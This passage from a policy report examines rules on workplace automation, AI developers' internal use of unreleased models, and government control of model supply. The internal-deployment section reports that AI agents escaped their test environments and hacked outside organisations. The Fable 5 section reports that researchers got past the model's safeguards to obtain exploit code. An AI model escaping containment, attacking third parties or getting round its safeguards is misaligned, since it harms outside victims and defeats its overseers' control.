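The railroads' lawsuit is some evidence that the rule matters. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, they complained that the agency had ignored the labour cost of keeping two-person crews when they would otherwise have switched to one. Companies in a lawsuit have a reason to exaggerate their costs, but the railroads probably would not have sued over a rule that changed nothing. The court discounted the cost partly because the agency might approve one-person crews anyway.

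The safety argument is more doubtful. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, which opposes the rule, points out that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data show a need for two. The agency answers that the second person performs safety functions, and that a railroad might not notice their loss until something went wrong.

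A minimum-crew rule also doesn't fix the number of trains a railroad runs. A railroad that joins two trains into one long one needs one crew instead of two. In 2022 the chairman of the federal agency that oversees rail competition said the largest US railroads had cut their workforce by 29%, or about 45,000 people, over six years. Two-person crews were standard on their trains throughout that period.

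Rhode Island will require one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts starting January 1, 2027, so there are no results yet. According to PaymentsJournal's *Rhode Island’s Self-Checkout Law Could Become a National Model*, employees who monitor the machines may have no other duties, and a store that breaks the law pays a fine equal to one full shift's wages at its highest hourly rate. The grocery workers' union supported the law, Payments Dive reports, so cashiers will probably report violations.

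The fine may still be too small. Suppose a store pays its cashiers $18 an hour and its best-paid employee $22. Leaving one checkout unstaffed for eight hours saves $144 and risks a $176 fine. If each understaffed shift counts as one violation, the store saves money on average by breaking the law unless the chance of a fine is above 82%. A union in the store might make the chance that high, but stores without a union would face little risk of a fine.

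A store with two cashiers on duty could also comply without hiring anyone, by switching off all but six of its machines. Customers would then wait longer. Some supermarkets in Long Beach, California, closed their self-checkouts after the city adopted a similar ratio in 2025. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026) mentions no minimum number of cashiers for a store without self-checkouts.

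### Doctors who sign denials

In 2024, before the seven US states that Rinehart counts, California began requiring a person to take part in insurance coverage decisions. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may refuse coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary, whatever an algorithm recommends. A patient who is refused coverage has an obvious reason to ask who made the decision.

But a company can satisfy such a rule with almost no human judgement. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. An algorithm flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased, and said the process sped up payment for routine claims and didn't deny anyone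 care, because the patients had already been treated.

Issuing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. If the doctors had spent ten minutes on each file, they would have needed 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for the same two months. Requiring human review is either expensive or close to meaningless, depending on how long the review takes.

Even conscientious reviewers can start approving the software's recommendations without checking them. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor who reads every file for ten minutes finds, on average, one error for every 200 minutes of work. Agreeing with the software takes a click, while disagreeing means opening the file and writing down a reason. An employer that measures doctors by the number of cases they finish will see the careful ones as slow. Even without that pressure, most people would start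 to trust the software after a few hundred correct recommendations.

The claims system's log of when a doctor opened and closed each case exposes this. ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees, but an insurance regulator could demand the logs. It could also require a minimum review time, or send reviewers deliberately wrong recommendations to see whether they catch them. A minimum time would be crude, since some denials are obvious, but it would be much easier to check than a duty to use independent judgement.

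Patients' complaints are a weak substitute. KFF has found that people appeal fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers deny in the federal insurance marketplace. Nobody seems to have compared insurers' staffing or denial rates between US states with and without these laws, which would be the best test of whether the laws have any effect.

The laws mostly concern refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims without human review and prepare refusals for a doctor to sign. When the clerks and nurses who used to do that work leave, the insurer doesn't have to replace them, as long as it keeps enough doctors to sign.

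### Dockworkers and works councils

Unions can negotiate over the technology itself. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, broke off contract talks in June 2024 after finding that an automated gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without its members. The terminal hadn't needed anyone's permission to install the gate, and the union learned about it because its members worked there.

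A three-day strike closed ports from Maine to Texas that October. The contract that followed runs until September 2030, raises wages by 62% and bars fully automated terminals and equipment. Operators can introduce semi-automated equipment only on agreed staffing terms, which reportedly include a new job for each additional crane. The ban on full automation is stronger than any government rule in this section because it applies even to machines that are safe and work well. The government's role was to make collective agreements enforceable and let workers strike.

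Few office workers could get such a contract. A few thousand dockworkers can stop a port and cost importers large sums within days, but an insurer could probably cope with a strike by its claims clerks, especially if software already does part of their work.

Dockworkers' unions have also accepted machines in exchange for money. In 1960 the West Coast union agreed to let employers mechanise in return for job guarantees and a fund for early retirement. Registered dockworkers kept their jobs, and the workforce shrank as they retired.

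German works councils aren't allowed to threaten strikes, but employers legally need their agreement before introducing a technical system for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have ruled that the system only has to be capable of monitoring, so the rule covers most office software, nearly all of which records who did what. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, councils have also been entitled to an outside expert when they need to assess AI.

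But the power depends on monitoring, not on what the AI does to jobs. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The council had no veto because employees used their own accounts in a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. If the company had bought accounts that gave it access to usage records, it would probably have needed the council's agreement.

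Works councils have less power over job cuts. When a German company plans large cuts, the council can force it to negotiate and to pay compensation under a "social plan", but can't veto the cuts. The six months of talks at Allianz Partners fit this pattern. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a council, although most large ones do.

The best evidence on what such protection achieves comes from industrial robots. Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs in German local labour markets, but new service jobs fully offset the losses. Workers already employed at a plant were more likely to stay there, often doing new tasks. The burden fell mainly on young people entering the labour market. The study doesn't separate the effect of works councils from that of other German institutions, such as strong unions and dismissal law, but its findings are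 what one would expect if those institutions protect current employees and nobody represents the people a company would otherwise have hired.

### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

Dismissal law can also apply after a firm has automated a job. In China, where the government is pushing companies to adopt AI, several courts and arbitration panels have decided that replacing a worker with AI doesn't by itself justify dismissal.

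The most detailed case comes from Hangzhou. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that a man surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month checking the output of AI models for a tech company. Language models took over his job, and the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay. Zhou won in arbitration, and the company lost in two courts.

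Chinese law allows a dismissal with ordinary severance if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the employment contract impossible to perform. The court held that this typically means something like a merger or relocation. The company also hadn't shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and a 40% pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative. A Beijing arbitration panel had reasoned more generally, in a map data collector's case published in December 2025, that a company adopts AI voluntarily to stay competitive, so it can't shift the risk onto its employees.

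These rulings make dismissals more expensive but don't forbid the software. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou whose employer had paid him 41,000 yuan. The court ordered it to pay another 35,000, which raised the cost by about 85%, to 76,000 yuan. The employer could still recover that fairly quickly if the software really does the designer's job.

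The dismissed employee exposes the automation, and the company has to prove its reason for the dismissal, so employers have an incentive to choose their reasons carefully. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the Hangzhou court as noting that the company's grounds weren't "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". The next employer may blame falling sales and leave out the AI. When they talk to investors, American companies have the opposite incentive, to attribute job cuts to AI. This is a good reason to distrust both kinds of statement.

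Fortune (2026) reports that the same court stated a broader principle, that companies can't unilaterally lay off employees or cut pay because of technological progress. The principle doesn't bind courts elsewhere in China, though courts publish such cases to guide others. Enforcement is also uneven. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the government lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

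A company can avoid the rulings by hiring fewer people, or by letting a first fixed-term contract expire and paying ordinary severance. Nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find a job in June 2026, probably mostly because of a weak economy. The rulings don't help them, and may make companies slightly more reluctant to hire because employees become more expensive to dismiss.

### What the rules cost employers

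Employers argue that such rules raise costs and drive work away. The evidence from ports supports the first claim better than the second. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that automated ports had 15–35% lower operating costs than conventional ones but were 7–15% less productive. A ban on full automation therefore keeps operating costs higher, though it may not make ports slower. Automated terminals are also very expensive to build, so some operators wouldn't have built one even without a ban.

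Importers will move cargo to another coast if the alternative is bad enough. In 2022, congestion at West Coast ports and fear of a strike after the dockworkers' contract expired sent so many shipments east that New York and New Jersey overtook Los Angeles as the busiest US container port for several months. Automation rules played little part in that shift. Importers would find it harder to escape the ILA's contract, because it covers nearly all the major container ports on the East and Gulf coasts. An importer that leaves Savannah for Charleston finds the same restrictions there.

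A second crew member adds more to the cost per container on a short train than on a long one. Suppose the extra worker costs a railroad $600 a day. On a train with 200 containers, that is $3 per container, which is unlikely to make customers switch to trucks. On a train with 15 containers, it is $40 per container, and a customer might switch, particularly in Texas, where trucks can now drive themselves. Short lines therefore have a stronger complaint than the big railroads. According to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, the rule lets some railroads that already ran one-person crews continue, which reduces the damage.

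Office work is easier to move than a port or a railway, so the employers' argument should be stronger there, but that depends on whom the rule protects. California's rule on insurance denials is tied to the patient, so an insurer can't avoid it by moving its reviewers to Texas. Works councils and dismissal law protect people employed in a particular country, so a German company can generally hire its next ten clerks in Poland, or leave the positions empty, without asking its works council.

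## AI companies' use of their own unreleased models

AI developers use their most capable models internally before selling them, but they have no equivalent of a bank examiner. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Pistillo (2025) reports in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that Anthropic let its staff use several provisional versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model.

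### Why the strongest models work inside first

A company's own engineers can use a new model while the company tests it and adds safeguards before selling it. Stix and colleagues argue that companies also have a competitive reason to wait. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that does some of their work can be worth more to its developer than to customers. The developer can use it to build a better successor and pull further ahead, while selling it would give rivals the same help. Stix and colleagues think companies may therefore release less, and may never sell some of their best models.

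AI companies' internal models can do more than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal model may also be able to edit the company's code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

Most AI rules apply at release. Kwon and Casper trace this to product safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from use outside the company. Release also suits regulators because it happens on a known date and creates users who complain. A government can also threaten to keep a product off the market, as the European Commission now can with AI models, but that threat is weak against a company that doesn't plan to sell it.

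The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would require developers to give the government their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. Developers that refused couldn't deploy their models. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer that used its model only internally could refuse without triggering the ban.

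### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared that bill with California's Senate Bill 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and found three gaps.

It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. When a company uses a model to help write its successor, the activity is both useful work and research, so the company can call it research and claim an exemption.

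Rules tend to require an assessment at a fixed moment, while an internal model can change every day. Where a rule requires a new assessment after a "material" change, the company usually decides what is material. Suppose a developer updates a model every week for 12 weeks, each update raises its score on some test by 3%, and the developer treats an update as material only if it raises the score by at least 10%. The score ends up 43% higher without triggering a new assessment. Comparing each version with the last one assessed would fix this, but only if somebody checked the comparison.

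Regulators may not know that an internal model exists. To establish that a law applies, they often need to know how much computing power a company used or what a model can do, but they can't demand those facts until they have established that the law applies.

Stix and colleagues are more hopeful about scope, because most of the legal texts they read left room for a broad meaning of "deploy". However, they were describing readings that a court might accept, and some of the texts were only proposals. They also published in April 2025, before California and New York adopted a narrow definition that leaves out internal use. Kwon and Casper are therefore the better guide to the American laws. The broad reading still matters in Europe because the AI Act's wording leaves more room for it. Even there, it would close only the first gap, because regulators may still be unable to check whether a company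 is meeting its duties.

### California's SB 53

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) deals with internal use in several places:

- The developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
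- The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.
- The developer may send the Office of Emergency Services its summaries of internal risk assessments on a reasonable schedule of its own instead of every three months.
- The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the report must state whether internal use was involved.
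- Employees who work on the risk of such incidents can report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

A company must publish a detailed report on a model's risks only when it deploys the model to others, so it never has to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as "a continuous feedback loop". This is a fair answer to the complaint that AI rules check a model only once, but almost all the information comes from the developer. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when its use has become extensive.

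A company that does not assess internal risk has no assessment to summarise. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes this point in proposed amendments to California's law, published alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. It also notes that most of the law's categories of critical safety incident apply only when someone has been physically harmed. If a thief copied an unreleased model, the developer would have to report it only if the theft led to death or injury. A cyberattack by an escaped agent often would not count as a critical safety incident either. California has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition.

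The computing threshold may be an even larger gap. LawAI expects more efficient training to soon produce models below 10^26 operations that outperform today's best. This may already be happening. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53's internal-use clauses would not cover those models.

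The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. The most useful part of the penalty clause is that it also covers a company's failure to follow its own published framework. A whistleblower then has to show only that the company did not follow that framework, which is much easier than proving that an internal model was dangerous.

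### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026 to resemble California's law. The two laws have nearly the same clauses on frameworks and internal use and differ mainly in enforcement.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Recipient of internal-risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
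| Different reporting schedule | Developer chooses | Office must agree |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No |

Registration is the closest either law comes to prior approval. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, so the duty begins before release. But the statement gives the office names, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't list the company's models.

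New York's office can also write rules, a power that California's lacks, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use this power to define what counts as extensive internal use, for instance by the number of employees who rely on a model. The department already supervises banks, so it has more experience questioning firms about their internal models than an emergency agency does.

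### The AI Act and its research exemption

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are models set up for some use. The rules for models apply when a company places a model on the EU market, while the rules for systems also apply when a company puts a system into service, including for its own use.

Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo, argue that the model rules can also cover internal models. A developer that connects a model to its own code and tools has built a system. Under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider puts a system containing it into service. Pistillo still considers the question open. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but doesn't create duties by itself, and American developers can do most of their internal work outside the EU.

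Two exemptions in the EU AI Act make it harder to argue that the Act covers companies' internal use of unreleased models. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers models such as those that safety researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, but not a model that speeds up the development of a commercial product. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. A company could rely on it for almost anything it does with an unreleased model, unless regulators can show that the model was already in service.

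The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. It does more about internal use than the Act itself:

- Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks.
- They must update their assessment if the model's abilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools. The company judges whether a change is material.
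- They must report serious incidents even if they never release the model.
- They owe the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, the office mainly gets the company's general safety framework.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked both for more information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, but lawyers said the research exemption put testing out of the office's reach. The Commission could respond that the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could begin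 in December or January, and the maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. Article 2(8) protects the testing of a model before release, and the Act would discourage safety testing if a failed test automatically led to a fine. But an attack on another company's servers goes beyond a test, and the harm to its victims is the same whether or not the model was for sale.

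LawAI suggests how the Act could apply to the OpenAI case despite the exemption. The agents mainly responsible ran on an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, before the agents got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The Act more naturally covers an incident involving a released model, and a complete report on the incident would have to include the internal model too. If OpenAI had used only the internal model, the Commission would have a much weaker case, though the harm would have been the same.

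The EU AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a serious incident mentions harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind courts. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway, but it did not report an earlier incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software library with packages.

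### Auditors and a 14-day wait

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to do more than these laws require. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, they committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

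An auditor with access to a company's logs could check which models its staff use, with what permissions, and whether the company follows its own safety rules. Unless the auditor publishes its findings, the public could confirm only that the auditor exists. Neither of the accord's deadlines determines what an auditor may see or publish.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year and give it unredacted documents and anything else it reasonably needs. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and officials could read the full report. Developers couldn't make the fee depend on the result, and from 2029 they could hire only verifiers accredited by New York. These rules would reduce the usual conflict of interest but not remove it, because developers would still choose and pay their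 own verifiers.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every three months, its capabilities researchers would have to use the previous one about 15% of the time. During that time, they would lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them.

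Outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait because it begins and ends inside the company. Its start is also hard to define, because Anthropic's staff used versions of Opus 4.6 during training. The wait could run from the first usable version or from the finished model. An auditor would need fixed definitions of "new model" and "capabilities research", along with records of who used the model for what. Anthropic could make the promise easier to enforce by writing it into the safety framework that California requires it to publish. Breaking it would then violate SB 53, at least for models above the computing threshold.

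### Federal preemption of rules on AI development

Congress could override the laws in California and New York. The Trump administration has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". It has also asked for state laws that regulate AI development to be preempted, as DWT explains.

In June 2026 six members of the House, three from each party, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for public comment. It would stop US states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let them regulate use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Internal deployment could fall into either category. If Anthropic uses Claude to write the code for the next Claude, a court could call that use of one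 model or development of another.

A document from Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, resolves some of this by listing the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize". The federal rules would also require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and state attorneys general could enforce them. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The draft might therefore be stricter on internal use than the laws it would replace.

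The draft's critics are more worried about future laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says it would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling". For example, New York couldn't easily add outside verification, and California might be unable to adopt a broader definition of incidents. This is a serious drawback because legislators are still learning what to ask for. It would be smaller if the federal rules covered models below 10^26 operations and included independent checks.

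### Secrecy and safety research

Developers have two main objections to reporting on internal work. The reports could reveal how they build and test their models, which is some of their most valuable information. A regulator's files could leak, or a competitor could request them under public records laws. Reporting could also slow safety research. Researchers need models without safeguards, or with deliberate flaws, to find out what can go wrong, and they may avoid an experiment if they have to justify it to an official first.

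Kwon and Casper accept that the secrecy concern is legitimate but point to industries that have dealt with it. Nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans before and during testing. California and New York already exempt summaries of internal risk from public records requests and restrict which officials may read them. These protections don't eliminate the risk of a leak, but they suggest that a regulator should inspect the most sensitive material at the company instead of keeping its own copy, as bank examiners can do with a bank's records.

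For safety research, Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, whatever the company calls the project. A company would not have to report a flawed model that five researchers study on an isolated computer, but it would have to report one that writes much of its code or can start training runs. Companies would still describe their own uses, so a dishonest one could hide some. A limit based on the total computing power a model uses would be easier to check, but would cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

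The objection about research would be strong against a rule requiring permission for each experiment, but none of these laws requires that. Summarizing completed assessments each quarter takes a developer little time. The developers' objections are therefore much better reasons to design reporting rules carefully than to exempt internal use from them.

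## Control over the supply of models

Unlike AI developers, most firms that automate office work depend on other companies for their models and often for the computers that run them. A government that can't observe how an insurer uses AI internally could act on those suppliers instead.

### From chips to the user

| Link | Main suppliers | Governments with the most power over them | What a cut-off would stop |
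|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, United States | Future chips |
| AI chips | Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced | United States, Taiwan | New computers, but not those already installed |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 60% of the world market | United States, and any country where they have data centres | Rented computing |
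| Models | A handful of companies at the frontier, dozens just behind | United States for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; China for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek | Use of one company's models |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Any country where the stores operate | Phone apps |

The parts of the AI supply chain with the fewest suppliers are the furthest from any particular use. The same Nvidia chip can be used to match invoices or design drugs, so a government that restricts chips slows both. But an insurer that already owns its servers wouldn't be affected for years.

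App stores supply AI directly to users but matter little for office work. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores after Italy's data protection authority questioned the company. Anyone could still download DeepSeek's model files, and insurers don't install claims software from app stores.

Model developers are the most promising point of control for a government that wants quick results. Few companies develop frontier models, and one that runs its model on its own or rented servers can switch it off for every customer at once.

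### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against helping hackers. It also released a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either version "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026).

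The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it also restricted the company's internal use. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards, prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing the problem. Both accounts could be right, since officials may have lost trust in Anthropic over a minor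 flaw.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Customers got Fable back on July 1, after 19 days.

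A company whose invoice software ran on Fable lost access to the model on the evening of June 12, although probably no official knew that the software existed. The government's order therefore did affect AI use inside the firm. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes, and so did its competitors' models. The company could have resumed matching invoices as soon as its engineers switched to another model, so the order probably did very little to slow office automation.

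### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. It has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Lutnick cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows controls on items that might reach foreign military intelligence. For the order to be lawful, the department probably had to win on three points:

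1. **The models are controlled technology.** Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter named no such item.
2. **Answering a prompt counts as an export.** The department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software doesn't. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
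3. **The order can cover every foreigner.** The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia.

The department's best argument on the second point rests on distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model, giving access to it looks more like handing it over. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export. The paper's reading of the current rules seems better, though a court might have deferred to the government on national security.

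No court ruled on the controls. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

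A government can therefore stop a model for a few weeks on a doubtful legal theory, because the restriction can end before a judge rules. It may not even need an order. OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners after officials asked it to, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Stopping a model for years would be harder, since a customer or the developer would have time to win in court.

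Legion's complaint also shows how imprecise the order was. Officials were worried about hacking, but a company that makes software for lawyers lost access to its model. The exemptions of June 26 were more selective, but they applied to named customers rather than to particular uses of the model.

### Keeping a model out of a market

Most governments can't give orders to a developer in the United States, but they can restrict its sales in their own country. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales. These powers also cover foreign developers that sell in the EU.

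The Commission can use these powers if a developer breaks its duties under the AI Act or if a model poses a serious risk across the EU. It has no grounds to act against a model just because an insurer has used it to replace claims clerks. By early December the Commission had apparently not forced any model off the market.

Italy had already blocked ChatGPT under privacy law, on April 1, 2023. Its data protection authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. Italians regained access in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

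*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the public activity of Italian software developers with that of Austrian, French and Spanish ones in the week before and the week after Italy blocked ChatGPT. It covers more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Experienced Italian developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop on routine tasks. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to be productive on the first two working days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down.

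The study also found tentative evidence that Italians turned fairly quickly to virtual private networks (VPNs) and encrypted routing, which hide a user's location. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, without these tools because the authority had blocked only ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list the chatbots Claude and Bard as alternatives, but few Italians could have used them, since Google had so far opened Bard only to people in the US and UK.

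The productivity results are out of date, because AI now writes far better code than it did in 2023, and a block today would reduce developers' productivity much more. The evasion results are more likely to still apply, at least to individuals. A large insurer's lawyers would probably not let it run its claims desk through a VPN, so a block should work better on firms than on the public. But the insurer could lawfully buy a competing model that the authority hadn't blocked.

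### What suppliers know about their customers

A government could act on one use of a model, instead of the whole model, only if the supplier knew what its customers were doing. Suppliers know quite a lot about this. For its Economic Index of September 2025, Anthropic had Claude classify a million requests that businesses' software had sent to Claude. In 77% of them the business handed over a whole task, compared with about half of conversations in Anthropic's own app. About 44% of the businesses' requests concerned computing and mathematics.

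That is more than New York's labour department has learned from its layoff notices, but several things stay hidden:

- **Resold models.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their clouds, and the study covered only requests sent to Anthropic directly.
- **Software companies in between.** If an insurer buys claims software from a company that uses Claude, Anthropic's customer is the software company.
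- **Deleted data.** Suppliers commonly promise business customers to delete their data within about 30 days, and some customers negotiate immediate deletion. Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says that this has "real costs for us with customers".
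- **Business accounts.** OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT, published in 2025, covered only consumer accounts.

The data don't show the most important fact for labour policy, which is whether a company kept its clerks or dismissed them. A request to match an invoice with an order looks the same in both cases.

### Rules on terms of use

A model supplier's terms can forbid a use for all its customers at once. A government could therefore require suppliers to ban, for example, using their models to refuse insurance claims without a doctor's review. An insurer that broke the ban would risk losing access to the model, which could hurt it more than a fine. No government seems to have tried this with office automation.

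Suppliers' terms mostly don't restrict automation inside firms. Anthropic requires human review when customers use Claude for high-risk purposes, including insurance and legal advice, but since September 2025 it has said that this requirement applies only to output that reaches consumers. OpenAI's ban on tailored legal advice without a licensed professional didn't change how ChatGPT behaved.

Usage terms work better when a forbidden request looks different from a permitted one. Anthropic's classifiers can block requests to exploit software because the request itself shows its purpose, although the stricter version also blocks more harmless coding work. An insurer's request for a refusal letter doesn't show whether a doctor will read the letter. The insurer could also split the job into separate requests for a summary of the file, a list of exclusions in the policy, and a polite letter, none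 of which a filter would have reason to block.

The supplier also loses revenue whenever it enforces such a term, and some governments want looser terms. Just Security notes that the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Models that firms have already downloaded

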